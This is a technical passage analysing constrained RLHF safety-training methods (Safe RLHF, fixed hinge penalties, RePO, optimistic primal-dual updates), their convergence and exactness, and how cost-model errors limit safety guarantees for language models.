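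"Safe RLHF" fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Human labelers judged 53.08 percent of the model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before fine-tuning and 2.45 percent after, and its helpfulness also improved. The later rounds also used new training prompts, new reward and cost models and a tighter cost limit, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the multiplier.

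A separate comparison, judged by GPT-4, tested fixed linear penalties with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other, while weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjusted multiplier.

### What the KL term does to a fixed multiplier

The KL term removes the ties that a linear penalty produces at the correct weight in an ordinary CMDP. KL divergence is strictly convex, so if two different policies tied for the best penalized score, an even mixture of them would score higher than both. Over all stochastic policies, each multiplier therefore has exactly one optimal policy, and at λ* this policy is the constrained solution. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give its formula:

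π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp[(r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β].

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses a test problem that matches the running example with a KL term added. The reference policy takes the risky action with probability 0.3, the limit is 0.3, and β is 0.05. The table shows the optimal p for several multipliers.

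| Multiplier λ | No KL term | β = 0.05 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The randomized policy p = 0.3 is now the unique optimum at λ = 1, so the counterexample about randomized optima no longer applies. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about Markov rewards, because the KL term depends on the policy's own probabilities and so is not a fixed reward for each state and action.

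The multiplier λ still has to be accurate. Chittepu and colleagues show that the expected cost falls at a rate of Var(c)/β as λ rises, where Var(c) is the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. In the example, to bring the cost within 0.01 of the limit, λ must be within about 0.05 of its correct value when β = 1, but within 0.0024 when β = 0.05. As β approaches zero, the smooth curve approaches the jump from p = 1 to p = 0.

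The correct multiplier also depends on β and the reference model. If the reference policy took the risky action half the time, λ* would be 1 + 0.85β, which is 1.04 for β = 0.05 and 1.85 for β = 1. A designer who replaces the reference model after each round of training, as Dai and colleagues did, has to find λ* again each time.

These results make the comparison with fixed weights in Safe RLHF less decisive. If training could choose among all stochastic policies, some fixed weight would give the same solution as the constraint. With a small β, that weight could lie between 1 and 2 and still produce a noticeably different policy from either, so the seven tested weights may not have included it.

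Chittepu and colleagues use the formula to find λ without training the language model. They sample several responses to each prompt in a small set and reweight them by exp[(r − λc)/β]. They then use binary search to find the λ at which the reweighted average cost equals the limit. Their method, Lagrangian reward augmentation, uses r − λc to choose among new responses from the frozen model.

When they chose the best of several complete responses, which only approximates the policy in the formula, the average cost crossed the limit near the calculated λ. Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods they tested with Llama-3.2-3B. Their bound on the error in λ shrinks with more samples, but it has a constant that grows exponentially in 1/β. When rewards, costs and λ are all at most 1 in absolute value and β = 0.1, that constant exceeds 10³⁴, so the bound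 gives no practical guarantee.

### Multiplier updates that settle

Training may not reach the optimum even when it is unique. In the test problem by Li and colleagues, ordinary primal-dual updates failed to converge with step sizes of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier. The KL term, with β = 0.05, damped the oscillation too weakly. In a linear approximation near the solution, simultaneous natural-gradient steps converge only if β exceeds 0.21 times the multiplier's step size, or about 0.13 in this problem.

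Their remedy is an optimistic primal-dual method, which predicts the next policy and multiplier and uses the predictions to correct the current update. They prove that the latest policy converges to the constrained optimum at a geometric rate when the method can choose any stochastic policy. When the policy is represented by a network, they prove convergence only to a neighborhood of the optimum, and the size of that neighborhood depends on the errors in each policy update.

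In the language-model version, the multiplier update replaces the current excess cost gₜ with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. Over the run, the added gₜ − gₜ₋₁ terms sum to the current excess cost plus a constant. The update is therefore proportional-integral control of ln λ, with equal weight on the proportional and integral terms, and is close to the remedy that Stooke and colleagues proposed for robots. In an experiment with Alpaca-7B, this update produced higher reward and better safety than the ordinary one. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose large step sizes that make the ordinary method unstable, so the experiment does not compare two well-tuned methods.

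In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a constrained problem as a minimax problem over the policy and a multiplier from a bounded set. When that set is the interval from 0 to κ, this is exactly the hinge penalty. Their proposition requires only that the set contain an optimal multiplier, which is not enough for a network, as the two-choice example with reward θ² showed.

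Their convergence theorem for concave problems also requires strong concavity in the multiplier, whereas the Lagrangian is linear in it. Subtracting μλ²/2 would satisfy this condition, but it turns the hinge into the Huber penalty with width μκ, so the proof would apply to a penalty that is no longer exact.

### A fixed hinge weight for language models

With a large enough weight, a hinge penalty would remove the need to search for an accurate λ. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a penalty and cites exact penalty theory as its basis. It also replaces the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels.

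Their theorem is weaker than an exact penalty result. If rewards are at most R_max in absolute value and κ ≥ R_max/ε, the best penalized policy earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum and exceeds the limit by at most ε. Any policy with a larger violation scores below R_max − κε ≤ 0, while the constrained optimum scores at least 0 because the proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If rewards can be negative, the required κ doubles.

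The theorem by Pandit and colleagues would require an infinite weight to rule out every violation. Under the Slater bound, if rewards are nonnegative and some safe policy has margin m, any weight above R_max/m rules out violations at the optimum. In the running example, a weight of 3.34 is enough, while the theorem by Pandit and colleagues requires 100 just to keep the violation below 0.01. But their theorem requires neither a safe policy with margin nor a zero duality gap, so it also covers the best policy that a given network can represent.

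The theorem may guarantee nothing at the weight used in training. The training settings list κ = 20 and a clipping range of 50 for scores. If rewards can reach 50, the theorem allows a violation of up to 50/20 = 2.5, which rules nothing out because the cost lies between 0 and 1.

The algorithm checks whether a minibatch's average cost exceeds the limit and, if so, adds 20 times the cost gradient from the same minibatch. The settings list a batch size of four per device, with gradients accumulated over eight batches. Accumulation does not make the check more accurate if each small batch is checked separately. In the running example, a shared batch of four and a weight of 20 gave p = 0.02 instead of 0.3 because of Jensen bias. If the check pooled four devices, p would be about 0.10, and if it also pooled the eight accumulated batches, about 0.23. A KL term makes the policy less sensitive to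 this bias but does not remove it. With β = 1 and a reference probability of 0.3, p for batches of four rises only from 0.02 to 0.05.

Pandit and colleagues define the cost as a probability between 0 and 1 but list limits of −0.4 and −0.5. If these limits applied as written, every batch would exceed its limit and the cost gradient would never switch off. The penalty would then be linear in the cost, with weight 20, and the limit would have no effect on training.

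A difference in sign conventions may explain the negative numbers. Dai and colleagues write the constraint as E[c] + d ≤ 0, so d = −0.4 means a limit of 0.4. That would be consistent with the cutoff of 0.5 that Pandit and colleagues use when they plot safe and unsafe responses. But an average harm probability of 0.4 is a very loose limit. If the probabilities were accurate, an exact penalty would let the model give harmful answers 40 percent of the time whenever that earned more reward.

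### What the ablations separate

Pandit and colleagues tested the cost model and the penalty separately on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They trained a policy for each combination and generated one response per prompt. People and WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, judged the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, human judges | Safe and helpful, human judges | Safe, WildGuard |
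|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | Adjusted multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The hinge added 10.5 percentage points to the share of safe responses with the old cost model and 20.5 points with the new one. The new cost model added 14 points under the multiplier method and 24 points under the hinge. A second test on the group's own prompts had the same pattern, with 64.0, 70.3, 75.3 and 93.6 percent safe. Of the safe responses, 93 percent were helpful with both changes, compared with 82 percent with neither.

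With 200 prompts, each share has a standard error of about 2 to 3.5 percentage points, so the larger gains are unlikely to be due to the chance selection of prompts. The results do not include repeated training runs, which could differ by more than these standard errors.

Replacing the multiplier with the hinge also changes both the shape and the strength of the penalty. The hinge's weight of 20 may have been much larger than the multiplier the other method reached. A fixed linear penalty with weight 20 would separate the two effects and show whether the question about negative limits matters. The comparison measures safe responses rather than average cost against the limit, so it provides no direct evidence of exactness.

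Pandit and colleagues also varied the weight. With an adjusted weight between 3 and 10, many responses to the attack prompts still had costs above 0.5. With a fixed weight of 30, every response had a cost below 0.5, but helpfulness dropped considerably. They used 20 in the main experiments as a compromise.

An exact penalty would not require this compromise, because raising its weight past the threshold does not change the optimal policy. A linear penalty or a hinge with a noisy check would produce the observed decline, because both push the cost lower as the weight grows. The fixed penalty may therefore be useful for making a model safer even if it is not exact in practice.

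### When safe responses offset harmful ones

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still answer some prompts harmfully. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, so the average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. A better penalty would not help, because even an exact penalty reproduces a solution that the average limit permits.

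Their method, RePO, applies the hinge to each response and updates the weight by

λ ← min(λ + α · average of max(0, c), λ_max).

The weight never decreases, because the average hinge cannot be negative. Batch noise does not bias this penalty, because the penalty is an average of separate hinges. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs for one goal and then the other. The scores come from the Safe RLHF cost model.

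| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% |

On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO had similar average costs, but Safe RLHF produced more than twice as many unsafe responses. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average cost under Safe RLHF was well below zero, yet almost a quarter of responses were unsafe. RePO was trained on the same cost model that produced these scores, which may favor it. GPT-4, judging answers to a largely different set of prompts, rated a smaller share of responses safe than the cost model did, but it also rated RePO safer than Safe RLHF.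 For Alpaca-7B, it rated 72 percent of RePO's responses safe, compared with 51 percent of Safe RLHF's.

Peng and colleagues note that a strict requirement on every response probably fails the Slater condition. No policy can satisfy the requirement with slack, because the average hinge cannot be below zero. In a small problem without a KL term, a finite penalty weight can still be exact. With the KL term, no finite weight eliminates unsafe responses that the reference model can produce, for the same reason that Massiani and colleagues found with an entropy bonus. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(−λ · max(0, c)/β), which is never zero.

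This hardly matters for clearly harmful responses. With β = 0.1, raising λ by 1 makes a response with a cost of 1 about 22,000 times less likely relative to safe ones. A response with a cost of 0.01 becomes only 10 percent less likely, so the model still produces borderline responses.

RePO's practical update also differs from its objective. For an unsafe response, the update compares the cost with a critic's prediction, so an unsafe response that is less harmful than predicted can become more likely.

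Low costs on some prompts can offset high costs on others even when no cost is negative. Suppose a cost between 0 and 1 measures the probability of harm, and the limit on the average cost is 0.05. If 90 percent of training prompts are ordinary and have an average cost of 0.02, the model can meet the limit with an average cost of 0.32 on the other 10 percent. A user who sends only prompts of the second kind would get harmful answers about a third of the time. The limit bounds the average probability of harm only for the mixture of prompts used in training.

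### Errors in the cost model

Every guarantee in this setting applies to the cost that the cost model measures. The true average cost is the measured average plus the cost model's average error on the trained policy's responses. Test-set accuracy may not predict that error, because training favors helpful-looking responses whose harm the cost model underestimates.

If the cost model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses is e², then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error under the trained policy is at most e√K, where K is the average of (π/π_ref)² over the reference model's responses. Suppose e is 0.1 and the trained policy uses only responses that made up 1 percent of the reference model's output, in their original proportions. Then K is 100 and the bound is 1, the largest possible error for a cost between 0 and 1. Pandit and colleagues derive a similar term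 for choosing among several sampled responses. A strong KL term keeps the policy closer to responses like those on which the designer measured the error, but it also limits how much training can improve the policy.

Another problem is that false alarms count toward the cost limit. On a test set, the new classifier flagged 22 of 466 safe responses and missed 8 of 534 unsafe ones. If each flag counts as a cost of 1, a policy that produced only safe responses would have an average cost of 4.7 percent at the same false-alarm rate, nearly all of a 5 percent limit. With a 4 percent limit, the hinge would stay active, and training would push the policy to avoid topics and phrases that trigger false alarms.

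In the same test, the Safe RLHF cost model flagged 422 of the 466 safe responses, and its overall accuracy was 58 percent. Dai and colleagues had measured 85 to 96 percent for their cost models. Differences in the data, model version or cutoff could explain the gap, so the lower figure may not describe how the model performed in its original setting.

Pandit and colleagues blame rankings. In their toy example, a safe response gets a positive cost because many comparisons rank it as more harmful than another safe response. But the example keeps the number of safety labels fixed as the number of comparisons grows. In Dai and colleagues' published loss, each comparison also includes the safety labels of both responses. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels, the response in the example would get a cost of −0.45, which is below zero and therefore counts as safe. Rankings can still distort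 the scores, but this argument does not show that they must reverse the safety label.

Human judgment also limits accuracy. Annotators in the Safe RLHF project agreed on safety only 66.5 percent of the time. Experts reviewed 898 responses from the new policy that its cost model had classified as safe and found 56 of them, or 6 percent, unsafe.

Raising the penalty weight cannot correct such errors, because the penalty enforces the limit only on measured harm. A designer can instead have people label a sample of the trained policy's responses, estimate the error from the labels, and tighten the limit by that amount. Further training changes the responses, so the designer has to repeat the check.
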